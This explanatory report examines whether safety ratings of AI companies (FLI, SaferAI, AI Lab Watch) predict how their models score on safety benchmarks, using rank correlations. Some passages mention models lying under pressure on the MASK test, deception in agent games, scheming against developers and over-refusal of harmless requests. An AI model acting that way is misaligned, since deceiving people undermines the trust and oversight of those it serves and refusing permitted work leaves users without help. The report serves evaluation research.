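# Whether safety ratings of AI companies predict how safely their models behave

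## Company ratings, model tests and what prediction would mean

An AI safety rating grades how well a company manages the risks of the AI it builds. The best-known series comes from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that published its first AI Safety Index in November 2024. SaferAI, another nonprofit, scores companies' policies for handling severe risks. Other groups, many of them at universities, test the models instead, usually by sending each one the same prompts and scoring the replies. A buyer, regulator or investor who has only a company's grade would want to know whether it indicates how safely the company's models behave.

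A company with a poor safety rating can have a model that does well on safety tests. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Alibaba Cloud got a D- in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with 0.87 points on a scale where an A earns 4.0, and came sixth of nine companies. An appendix to the same document lists results on HELM Safety, a Stanford collection of five tests covering topics such as violent and fraudulent requests, social bias and needless refusals. Alibaba's model, Qwen3.6-max-preview, has the highest average there, 0.98 out of 1, just ahead of the models from OpenAI (0.97) and Anthropic (0.96), the two companies with the best ratings. This is only one case, and the result depends partly on the choice of tests. The Qwen model came fifth of eight on a different set in the same appendix, from the Center for AI Safety.

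### What each number is about

A company rating is a grade or score for a developer's safety practices, policies and disclosures. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the FLI grades as based largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, plus a survey that Alibaba did not answer. SaferAI rates only the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks, assessed on 65 criteria. The scores range from 8% to 34%. The paper then discusses how much safer the industry might become if weaker developers adopted their peers' best practices. That passage begins "Assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction", an assumption close to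 the one this report examines.

Because the ratings rely on documents, a developer that does careful safety work but publishes none of it will get roughly the same grade as one that does no such work. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, so Alibaba's D- may partly reflect a lack of disclosure. Grades can also be too high if companies don't do what their documents say. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, lists how far companies keep their voluntary commitments as an open gap.

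A model-level measurement is a test result for a particular model's behavior. Most come from safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. XSTest, one of the five parts of HELM Safety, pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are dangerous, to catch both harmful answers and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones). Such a score is concrete, but it applies only to the prompts and set-up used. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) tested five safety benchmarks with different ways of running and scoring each one. Changing the scoring procedure affected the results more than changing the prompts did, and the middle of the model ranking was unstable. When a rating and a test disagree, either may therefore be wrong.

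The trade publication eWeek warned corporate readers in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) that the index's grades do not certify how safely any one model performs in production. It recommended using the index to judge a vendor's governance.

### How a model comes to refuse or comply

A company's practices can affect its models' test results only if they affect the models themselves. Bengio and colleagues describe how training shapes what a model refuses. In pre-training, the developer feeds a model billions or trillions of examples of text and other content, which gives it broad knowledge but does little to teach it which requests to decline. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, refuses and acts. Developers show it examples of good replies, then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and training makes outputs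 like the highly rated ones more likely. Many developers also train the model against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model do what it was trained to refuse.

When developers put the finished model into a product, they can add filters that block harmful inputs and outputs. They can also add a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A refusal in a chat window may therefore come from the model's training, the system prompt or a filter. Benchmarks often test only some of these. According to AIMS's *XSTest*, a page from a Stanford lab that republishes the HELM responses, the runs that produced them used no system prompt. A developer that relies on product-level safeguards may do worse in such a test than its customers' experience would suggest.

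*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports an experiment with 13 models and several families of system prompt. All 13 refused more readily under prompts that encouraged refusal than under prompts that encouraged answering. But differences between models accounted for far more of the variation than the system prompts did, both in how readily the models refused and in how well they told unsafe requests from safe ones. A test without a system prompt therefore probably captures much of what distinguishes a model, though it can misjudge the deployed product.

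Safe behaviour also has more than one component, so a rating could track how often models refuse harmless requests but miss how often they comply with harmful ones, or the reverse. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and found almost no correlation (-0.03) between the two rates. On one benchmark, an Indian model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 11.7% of toxic ones. Alibaba's older Qwen-2.5-7B was below 1% on both measures.

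### Three meanings of "predict"

The weakest claim is agreement, meaning that on a given date, developers with better ratings also have models with better test scores. It is the easiest claim to check, because FLI publishes both sets of numbers together, but also the least useful, because anyone with the test scores can read them directly. Agreement matters mainly as a reason to trust the rating about behaviour that nobody has tested.

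Forecasting is a stricter standard, because today's rating has to predict how models that do not exist yet will behave. A regulator or a customer signing a long contract would want that kind of prediction. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) ranked Alibaba Cloud last of eight companies, with 0.98 points. The evidence sheet for that edition, *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), had no score for Alibaba's model at the time, Qwen3-Max. Anyone who took the December grade as a forecast would have expected a poor first result, but by the end of May a later Qwen model led the benchmark's table. The developer's last test score is a simpler forecast. If models from one developer tend to behave alike from one generation to the next, as Al Hasan and Biswas found for the Llama and Qwen families, the old score may forecast well on its own, and the rating would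 have to improve on it.

The third claim is that the rating adds information beyond capability, meaning how well a model performs tasks in general. Suppose the most capable models also behave best, and their developers have the best ratings. The ratings would then agree with the tests and might even forecast them, but a list of the most capable models would do just as well. Crediting safety practices with the result requires at least this third claim, and even that would not show that they caused it.

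### Measuring agreement between two orderings

Letter grades and benchmark averages have no common unit, so the natural comparison is between orderings. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho), does this. Rank the developers from best to worst on each list, take the difference d between each developer's two ranks, square the differences and add them up. With n developers and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

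The result is 1 when the orderings are identical, -1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Four companies from the July 2026 index, chosen only to show the arithmetic, give:

| Developer | FLI score | Rank | HELM Safety average | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 0.96 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2 | 0.87 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
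| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 3 | 0.98 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 4 | 0.67 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The squared rank differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. Alibaba alone lowers ρ from 1 to 0.4, because the other three companies are in the same order on both lists. Ranks also ignore the size of the gaps between scores, so Alibaba's lead of 0.02 over Anthropic counts for as much as Google DeepMind's lead of 0.20 over Mistral.

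The same tool can test whether a rating adds anything to capability. A partial correlation asks how far two orderings agree after removing what each shares with a third:

ρ(rating, behaviour, given capability) = (ρ_rb − ρ_rc ρ_bc) / √((1 − ρ_rc²)(1 − ρ_bc²))

where r, b and c stand for rating, behaviour and capability. If rating and behaviour correlate at 0.6, and each correlates with capability at 0.7, the partial correlation is 0.11/0.51, or about 0.22. Most of an apparently solid agreement would have gone.

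### Why the number of companies is the limit

If four items are ordered at random, nine of the 24 possible orders give a ρ of 0.4 or more. Having eight companies helps, but ρ must still reach about 0.74 before chance alone would produce a correlation that strong, in either direction, less than one time in twenty. With eight companies, an observed ρ of 0.7 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to about 0.95.

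Adding prompts to a test only makes each model's score more precise, and the scores are already fairly precise. The HELM version of XSTest has 450 prompts and covers 81 models, and AIR-Bench, another benchmark in the FLI appendix, uses 5,694 prompts. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmarks for AI agents (models that act through software tools) and estimated this imprecision for most of its measures. At worst, it was 13% to 25% of the typical spread between models.

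Adding more models from the same developer helps less than adding more developers, because a rating gives one grade per developer. Thirty Qwen models would all carry Alibaba's D-, so treating them as separate cases would count Alibaba thirty times. They would also tend to behave alike, since *Libra-Leaderboard* (2024) found that safety results correlate more strongly among models from one organisation than across organisations.

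Wang and colleagues found in their own data that correlations across a few models can be unreliable. With seven models, those better at recognising harmless behaviour in records of other agents' actions seemed worse at declining to carry out harmful tasks (ρ = -0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, which is about what chance would produce among unrelated rankings. The 18 models came from eight organisations, and leaving out one organisation at a time gave estimates from -0.22 to +0.39. Any correlation between company ratings and model tests is based on about the same number of developers, so there is the same reason to doubt it.

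### Why a rating and a test might match

Suppose the orderings do agree. At least four explanations are available, and more than one can be true at once.

Company ratings could predict model behaviour because good practices make better-behaved models. A developer that tests thoroughly before release finds more failures and can train them away. Al Hasan and Biswas offer some indirect support, attributing the stability of refusal behaviour within model families to post-training, which the developer controls. However, they compared finished models and did not vary the training themselves. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Google consistently in the top tier and suggested that this may reflect the companies' priorities, citing Anthropic's focus on safety. But with ten evaluations per model, no model differed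 significantly from the rest after correction for multiple comparisons. The four companies also share other traits that could explain the result, such as ample funding.

If companies' safety practices explain the match between their ratings and their models' behavior, the match should hold among developers of similar capability and within a single country. It should be strongest for the parts of a rating most closely related to training and testing. A whistleblowing policy doesn't directly change a model's parameters, so if whistleblowing grades correlated with refusals as strongly as risk assessment grades did, something other than the practices would probably explain the match. Changes in practices should also come before changes in the models' behavior.

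Money and capability are the obvious alternative explanation for a match between company ratings and model behaviour. They are confounders, factors that influence both and so can make them agree even if neither causes the other. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that can afford this can also hire people to attack its models before release, write safety frameworks and answer FLI's survey. If this explanation is right, the match should shrink towards zero when capability or resources are held constant. A rich developer with poor governance should still have well-behaved models, while a conscientious developer with little money should struggle to produce them.

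National regulation could also affect how models behave. The Future of Life Institute says the rating of three Chinese developers, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and DeepSeek, "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". A law that required every provider to block certain content would make models from one country behave alike, whatever their developers' grades. Such a law could bring grades and behaviour into line, but it could just as easily create a mismatch if the companies had little reason to publish policies of their own. Regulation alone doesn't seem to explain behaviour, though, since the three companies' models averaged 0.98, 0.81 and 0.80 on HELM Safety.

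The last explanation, which needs ruling out before the others, is that the rating already includes the test results. FLI grades six domains and averages them. The Current Harms domain has nine indicators, four of which are benchmark suites, including HELM Safety. If reviewers weighted the nine equally, the benchmarks would make up about 7% of the overall grade, but each reviewer sets the weights, so the true share is unknown. Some agreement between ratings and test results is therefore built in. If this overlap explains all of the agreement, the agreement should be concentrated in Current Harms and disappear from the other five domains. Alibaba's grades somewhat fit this pattern, with a C- in Current Harms and nothing above a D elsewhere. SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks offer a cleaner comparison because they come from policy documents and include no benchmark results.

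## How the company ratings are made and how far they agree

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and SaferAI read many of the same documents. FLI asks a panel of experts for an overall judgment of each company, based partly on its models' test results, while SaferAI works through a checklist and considers only one kind of document. A single researcher produces a third rating, AI Lab Watch. All three ratings place Anthropic first, but they differ on the companies below it, mostly because they count different things.

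### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose the nine companies in its July 2026 index mainly for the capability of their models. It started from the April rankings on Arena, a leaderboard that compares models, then considered which developers were still investing heavily and made sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but FLI kept it for one more edition. The index therefore mostly leaves out developers of weaker models, so it can't show whether its grades would predict how safely those models behave.

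FLI's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3. Most of it came from what companies publish, such as policies, research papers and system cards (the reports that accompany a new model), and the staff added news coverage and benchmark results. They also sent each company a survey of 35 questions, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so a company that ignores it loses credit on that indicator and also misses the chance to fill gaps in the public record.

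Seven outside experts, including machine learning professors and governance specialists, then gave the companies letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise. They used written descriptions of each grade. In Risk Assessment, for instance, a C means partial testing with little outside input, and an F means no credible assessment. The reviewers set their own weights for the indicators within a domain. FLI keeps the individual grades confidential and publishes only the averages, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

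These are the July 2026 grades. From left to right, the domains run roughly from evidence about models to evidence about the company.

| Developer | Overall | Current Harms | Risk Assessment | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance & Accountability | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | C+ | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
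| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D- | D+ | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | C- | F | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | C- | F | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | D- | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The letter grades appear to be rounded down. OpenAI's 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the Future of Life Institute gives it a C in its table but a C+ in its text. Any score below 0.7 is an F, so even Mistral, with five Fs and a D-, must have received better than an F from some reviewers. Small gaps in the overall scores deserve little weight. Z.ai leads Alibaba by 0.01, and one reviewer raising one of Alibaba's domain grades from a D to a C- could reverse their order.

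### What each domain observes

Current Harms is the only domain where reviewers see systematic tests of how models behave. Besides the four benchmark suites, it covers watermarks, user privacy, military use, serious incidents, and protection against users who retrain a model to remove its safeguards.

For Risk Assessment, the reviewers look at whether a company tested its model for dangerous capabilities, who else reviewed that work, and whether outsiders can earn money by reporting safety failures. On biological and chemical weapons, the Future of Life Institute's grading sheet lists nine kinds of evidence for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, including 350 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments. For DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, it lists only "Not Mentioned". Such tests mostly measure what a model can do rather than what it will agree to do. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as having "High" capability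 in this area, so a company can test thoroughly and get a good grade even when its model needs strong safeguards.

Some testing practices relate more directly to whether models refuse harmful requests. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new jailbreak that works universally against its safeguards on harmful biological questions. xAI pays for reports of conventional security flaws but excludes model behaviour from its programme.

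The Safety Frameworks grade concerns written policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published frameworks and lists features that recur in them, such as conditions for halting development, a timetable for evaluations, and internal and external oversight. Five of FLI's nine companies have a framework. The other four, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, have signed only general commitments, but Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-, partly because reviewers credited them for having safety teams. xAI has a framework and got a D.

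The remaining domains are less directly about the models. Existential Safety covers companies' plans for controlling much more powerful AI, their safety research and their monitoring of models in internal use. Governance & Accountability covers legal structure and whistleblowing. Reviewers judge Information Sharing by whether a company publishes its system prompts, which voluntary codes it has signed and how it lobbies on safety laws.

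Since the domains count equally but contain different numbers of indicators, some indicators probably count for more than others. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, the transparency of a company's whistleblowing policy would make up about 4% of its overall grade, and its HELM Safety result about 2%.

### How much of the grade comes from benchmarks

The four suites in Current Harms are HELM Safety, AIR-Bench, TrustLLM, which also covers truthfulness, fairness and privacy, and the Center for AI Safety's set, which includes tests of lying under pressure. The Future of Life Institute calls benchmark performance the clearest dividing line in the domain, but incidents could outweigh it, so the benchmarks' share of the grade differs between companies. xAI and Google DeepMind both average 0.87 on HELM Safety, but xAI got an F and Google DeepMind a C. Reviewers criticised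 xAI over reports that its Grok model had mass-produced sexual images of children and digitally undressed people. Meta's current model has no results on the four suites, so Meta's D- is based entirely on other evidence, including a $375 million jury finding over children's safety.

Removing the domain and averaging the published letter grades for the other five gives a rough check. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta stay in the first four places, in the same order. xAI rises from seventh to fifth, Alibaba stays sixth, Z.ai drops to seventh, and DeepSeek and Mistral tie for last. The changes in the middle may not be real, because an F can stand for any score from 0 to 0.69. But the large gap between the top four and the rest does not depend on benchmark results. Comparing FLI's overall grades with those benchmarks is therefore less circular than it might seem, at least for the top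 of the table.

### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered research papers and system cards as well as safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives several reasons for rating only the frameworks. A framework is a lasting commitment, whereas a research paper may describe something the company did once. Companies also differ greatly in how much they publish, so counting publications could favour large ones. The narrower scope should make SaferAI's scores less dependent on a company's resources, and the Emirati company G42 did come third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. However, SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

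The 65 criteria fall into four dimensions with equal weight:

- risk identification, which covers known risks, unknown ones and how each could lead to harm
- risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how much risk the company accepts and what measurements would trigger a response
- risk treatment, which covers security, safeguards against misuse and continued monitoring
- risk governance, which covers who decides, who can object and who audits

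Within each dimension, SaferAI gives more weight to the criteria it considers more important. It scores each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0% means the company doesn't mention the matter, and 100% means its treatment is exemplary. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher scored three of the dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. Unlike FLI, SaferAI publishes the reasoning behind every score, with quotations from the frameworks.

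One criterion asks whether a company states, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. Google DeepMind got 10%. It linked its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase, and it set no limit for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). xAI got 50% because it gave figures for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but nothing for loss of control. Meta got 75% for describing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud.

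Meta scored 75% on that criterion but only 10% on a related one, which asks for a limit that combines the severity of harm with its probability. Almost no company explained how it had arrived at its limits. Meta's score for risk tolerance as a whole was 22%, still the highest of the twelve companies. It scored 27% for risk analysis and evaluation, and 21% overall.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives overall scores of 34% to Anthropic, 33% to OpenAI, 24% to G42, 21% to Meta and 20% to Google DeepMind. Microsoft and Amazon each got 18%, xAI and NVIDIA each got 16%, Magic got 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The scores are for the companies' 2025 frameworks, before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. SaferAI had used the same number of criteria in its July 2025 ratings, which Semafor covered in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The Future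 of Life Institute mentions a further update in July 2026.

SaferAI found that no company scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. A developer could therefore keep every commitment in its framework and still release a model that complies with harmful requests more often than a rival's. Even a perfect record of keeping commitments would be weak evidence of how well the model would score on a refusal test.

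### Where the ratings agree and disagree

AI Lab Watch (2025) is Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard of what companies do to prevent AI catastrophes. It has seven weighted categories, and the three with the most weight are risk assessment (27%), preventing models from scheming against their developers (21%) and contributing to safety research (14%). Stein-Perlman describes the scores and weights as largely judgment calls and writes, "I endorse the words more than the numbers."

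Only five companies appear in all three ratings. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition is the closest in time to SaferAI's paper, so the table shows it next to the current edition.

| Developer | FLI, December 2025 | FLI, July 2026 | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | 34% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | 33% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | 20% | 21% |
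| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | 21% | 5% |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | 16% | 3% |

The rank correlation is 0.7 between FLI's December scores and SaferAI's, 0.7 between SaferAI's and AI Lab Watch's, and 0.8 between FLI's December scores and AI Lab Watch's. With FLI's July 2026 scores, the correlation between FLI and each of the other two rises to 0.9. Only five companies are compared, so a high correlation could arise by chance, and 14 of the 120 possible orders would give 0.7 or more. The ratings also differ in how far apart they place companies. SaferAI puts Meta and Google DeepMind one point apart, while AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind four times Meta's score.

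Most of that difference comes from what each rater counts. In AI Lab Watch's scorecard, Google DeepMind leads Meta by about 16 points. Nearly half of the lead comes from risk assessment, where Google DeepMind scored 29% and Meta 1%, and another quarter comes from safety research. SaferAI rewards commitments and gives no credit for published research or for evaluations a company has carried out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* credits Meta with firmer commitments than Google DeepMind on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind lost points for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

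SaferAI's order also depends on how its dimensions are weighted. Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta on risk treatment, 27% to 20%, but lower on the other three dimensions. If risk treatment counted double, Google DeepMind would rank slightly ahead of Meta. There is a reasonable case for that weighting for predicting how models behave, since risk treatment includes the safeguards against misuse.

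Differences in scope don't fully explain why the ratings disagree. The Future of Life Institute's Safety Frameworks domain covers the same subject as SaferAI's ratings, yet in December 2025 the institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+ in that domain. By July 2026 the gap had narrowed to a C against a C-. A checklist that deducts points for every "may" will probably give different results from an expert's overall impression, even when both are based on the same text. Reviewers' general opinion of a company might also influence their grades in each domain, but outsiders can't check because the individual grades are confidential.

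The three ratings also share evidence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) took the four indicators in its Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI, which also gave FLI the evidence behind SaferAI's own assessments, though FLI's reviewers did all the scoring. For Existential Safety, FLI used AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research and added newer papers. If SaferAI misread a framework or AI Lab Watch overlooked research, the mistake could carry over into FLI's grades. Agreement between the three ratings therefore supports them less than it would if the raters had gathered their evidence separately.

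### What the raters say about their limits

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that a company may do more or less than it writes down. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. SaferAI replies that it chose practices companies ought to document, so a low score shows a poor framework whatever the company does internally. That is a fair answer if the scores are meant to hold companies to account, but it doesn't help predict how their models behave.

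SaferAI also concedes that it scores whether a company has made a commitment, not how good the commitment is. A company could earn points for defining a danger threshold that is too high to catch anything, or for promising an audit and then hiring an unqualified auditor. SaferAI has no fix for this, because judging quality would require internal documents and data on how well the safeguards work. It answers concerns about subjectivity better, because readers who dispute a score can look up the reasoning and the quotation behind it.

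The Future of Life Institute (FLI) looks beyond written commitments, but it still has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, and its own findings give some reason to doubt that. It found that leaders' reassuring public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match commercial conduct, which made their commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well on quality, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. FLI also warns that benchmark results are a floor, because they leave out harms such as chatbots encouraging self-harm.

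### Assessment from inside the companies

Someone with access to a company's staff and data can check some of what raters must take on trust. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, though questions remain about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had similar concerns. Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their external testers, and OpenAI disclosed that external testing was completed only after a period of broad internal use. None of the twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* commits to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

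Audits could narrow the gap between what companies' documents say and what the companies do. Anthropic's framework provides for a third party to review the company's compliance with it about once a year, and SaferAI gave Anthropic 75% for this provision. The review covers only whether the company followed its procedures, so an audit like this could confirm that a rating describes the company accurately without showing whether its practices make its models safer.

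The Future of Life Institute points to an Illinois law, SB 315, that includes requirements for independent audits, but the institute's reviewers warned that such rules will matter only if regulators enforce them rigorously. Auditors also couldn't check Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral against their own frameworks, because these companies haven't published any.

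## Comparing company grades with benchmark results

Companies with better grades in the July 2026 AI Safety Index tend to have models that score better on safety benchmarks. This tendency appears in all four sets of results that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) collected, but it is moderate and comes mostly from three companies. Anthropic and OpenAI are usually near the top, and Mistral is last on all four. Among the five companies in between, the grades barely predict the scores.

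FLI's staff copied the test results from public leaderboards between 14 and 31 May 2026, using one leading model per company, and ran none of the tests themselves. Meta's current model, Muse Spark, has no results on any of the leaderboards, which leaves eight companies to compare. The tested version was sometimes newer than the one FLI considered for the rest of the grade. For xAI, all four sets of results are for Grok 4.3, while FLI's evidence on risk assessment concerned Grok 4.1.

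### What the four suites test

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues) averages five tests with equal weight. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 blunt requests that any model should refuse, such as how to make a bomb. HarmBench covers harassment, chemical weapons and misinformation. AnthropicRedTeam reuses prompts from people who were trying to provoke harmful answers, and XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound similar. BBQ tests for social bias with multiple-choice questions. In one, a Christian and a Muslim run from a bombing, and the model has to answer who planted the bomb. The correct answer is "I don't know".

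Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, grade the replies on every test except BBQ, where a program checks the answer against a key. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. Kaiyom and colleagues chose these two judges partly because other models refused to grade harmful text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, graded only 73% of one set of bad replies. But the choice means that an OpenAI model helps grade OpenAI's entry.

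AIR-Bench 2024 sorts its prompts into 314 risk categories drawn from government regulations and company policies. Every prompt asks for something that such a policy forbids. A language model judges the replies, and the score is the share of requests that the tested model appropriately refused, so higher is better. A model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would therefore get a perfect score.

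TrustLLM is the broadest suite, with more than 30 datasets on truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. Some tasks are simple classification and others require long free-text answers, so the scoring method varies. Scores also run from 0 to 1, where higher is better, but safety in the usual sense makes up only one sixth of the total.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, has a dashboard that averages each model's scores on six tests. The scale runs from 0 to 100, and lower is better. The tests include attacks on AI agents, pressure to lie, and text-based games in which a model can deceive or do harm. Scoring differs from test to test. To measure overconfidence, for example, the testers compare how sure a model says it is with how often it is right.

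A high score on the virology test, one of the six scores, is bad because the test measures how useful a model is on biology questions with both peaceful and dangerous uses, according to *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*, an issue of CAIS's AI Safety Newsletter. FLI instead describes the score as the rate at which a model refuses hazardous questions, which would make Mistral's 100 a perfect record and Anthropic's 42.3 a poor one.

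### The scores and the correlations

| Developer | FLI score | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
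| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

The CAIS column has no ties, so its rank correlation is easy to calculate by hand. Six of the eight companies have the same rank by grade and by score. The exceptions are Google DeepMind, third by grade and sixth by score, and xAI, sixth by grade and third by score. Each of these two companies' ranks differ by three places, so the squared differences add up to 18.

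ρ = 1 − (6 × 18) / (8 × 63) = 1 − 108/504 = 0.79

FLI does not publish such correlations. All those below are calculated here from its figures, with tied companies sharing the average of their ranks.

| Suite | Overall FLI score | Mean of the five domains without benchmarks | Overall score, without Mistral | Overall score, middle five companies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
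| AIR-Bench | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| TrustLLM | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| CAIS | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

With eight companies, a correlation must be at least about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level. Only the CAIS correlation is that high. The TrustLLM correlation is about 0.001 too low, and the other two are clearly below the threshold. One significant result out of four isn't strong evidence, particularly as all four comparisons use the same eight companies. Even the CAIS result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.96. Still, all four correlations are positive and none is small, which would be a little surprising if grades and scores were unrelated.

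The second column of correlations uses the average letter grade in the other five domains, leaving out Current Harms, which includes these benchmark results. If the overlap between grades and benchmarks were producing the agreement, all four correlations should fall. Two fall and two rise, and the average drops from 0.69 to 0.61. The overlap probably accounts for some of the agreement, but most of it remains when Current Harms is left out.

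The change is large for AIR-Bench, from 0.59 to 0.29. The main reason is Z.ai, which has the best AIR-Bench score of the eight companies. It ranks fourth by overall score but only sixth without Current Harms. Companies at that level have similar scores (Z.ai's five remaining grades are three Fs, a D- and a D), so a small difference between reviewers could undo much of the drop.

The last two columns give less support for using the grades. Without Mistral, the HELM Safety correlation falls from 0.66 to 0.49, and none of the four correlations reaches the roughly 0.79 needed for statistical significance with seven companies. Among Google DeepMind, Z.ai, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek, the correlations range from 0.05 to 0.36. Removing both ends of a ranking nearly always lowers a correlation, and five companies are too few to show that the true correlation is zero. But a buyer choosing among these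 five would learn very little about test scores from the grades.

### Companies that don't fit

Google DeepMind and Alibaba have the grades that differ most consistently from their benchmark results. Google DeepMind ranks third by grade but lower on every benchmark suite, and its best place is joint fourth, on HELM Safety. On CAIS, two tests account for much of its poor result. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.5 on hazardous virology questions, where lower is safer, compared with 42.3 for Anthropic's model. Gemini also scored 53.8 on MASK, which measures how readily a model lies under pressure, and only Mistral's model did worse.

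Alibaba ranks fifth of the eight companies by grade and no lower than fifth on any of the benchmarks. It comes first on HELM Safety, second on TrustLLM and joint third on AIR-Bench. FLI's reviewers called its benchmark performance "stronger than expected". The mismatch may come from the grade, which partly reflects how little Alibaba discloses, but it may also come from the tests. Qwen3.6-max-preview refuses nearly everything harmful in HELM Safety, yet it scored 99.5 on the virology questions, the same as Gemini.

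Z.ai's results are mixed. GLM 5.1 is first on AIR-Bench and second on MASK, but sixth on HELM Safety, mostly because it scored 0.46 on XSTest. It also has the lowest score on SimpleSafetyTests, 0.81. Over-refusal would normally explain such a low XSTest score and would also help on AIR-Bench, but it should raise the SimpleSafetyTests score, because refusing is always right there. Blank or cut-off replies might explain both low scores, but FLI's figures don't show whether they do.

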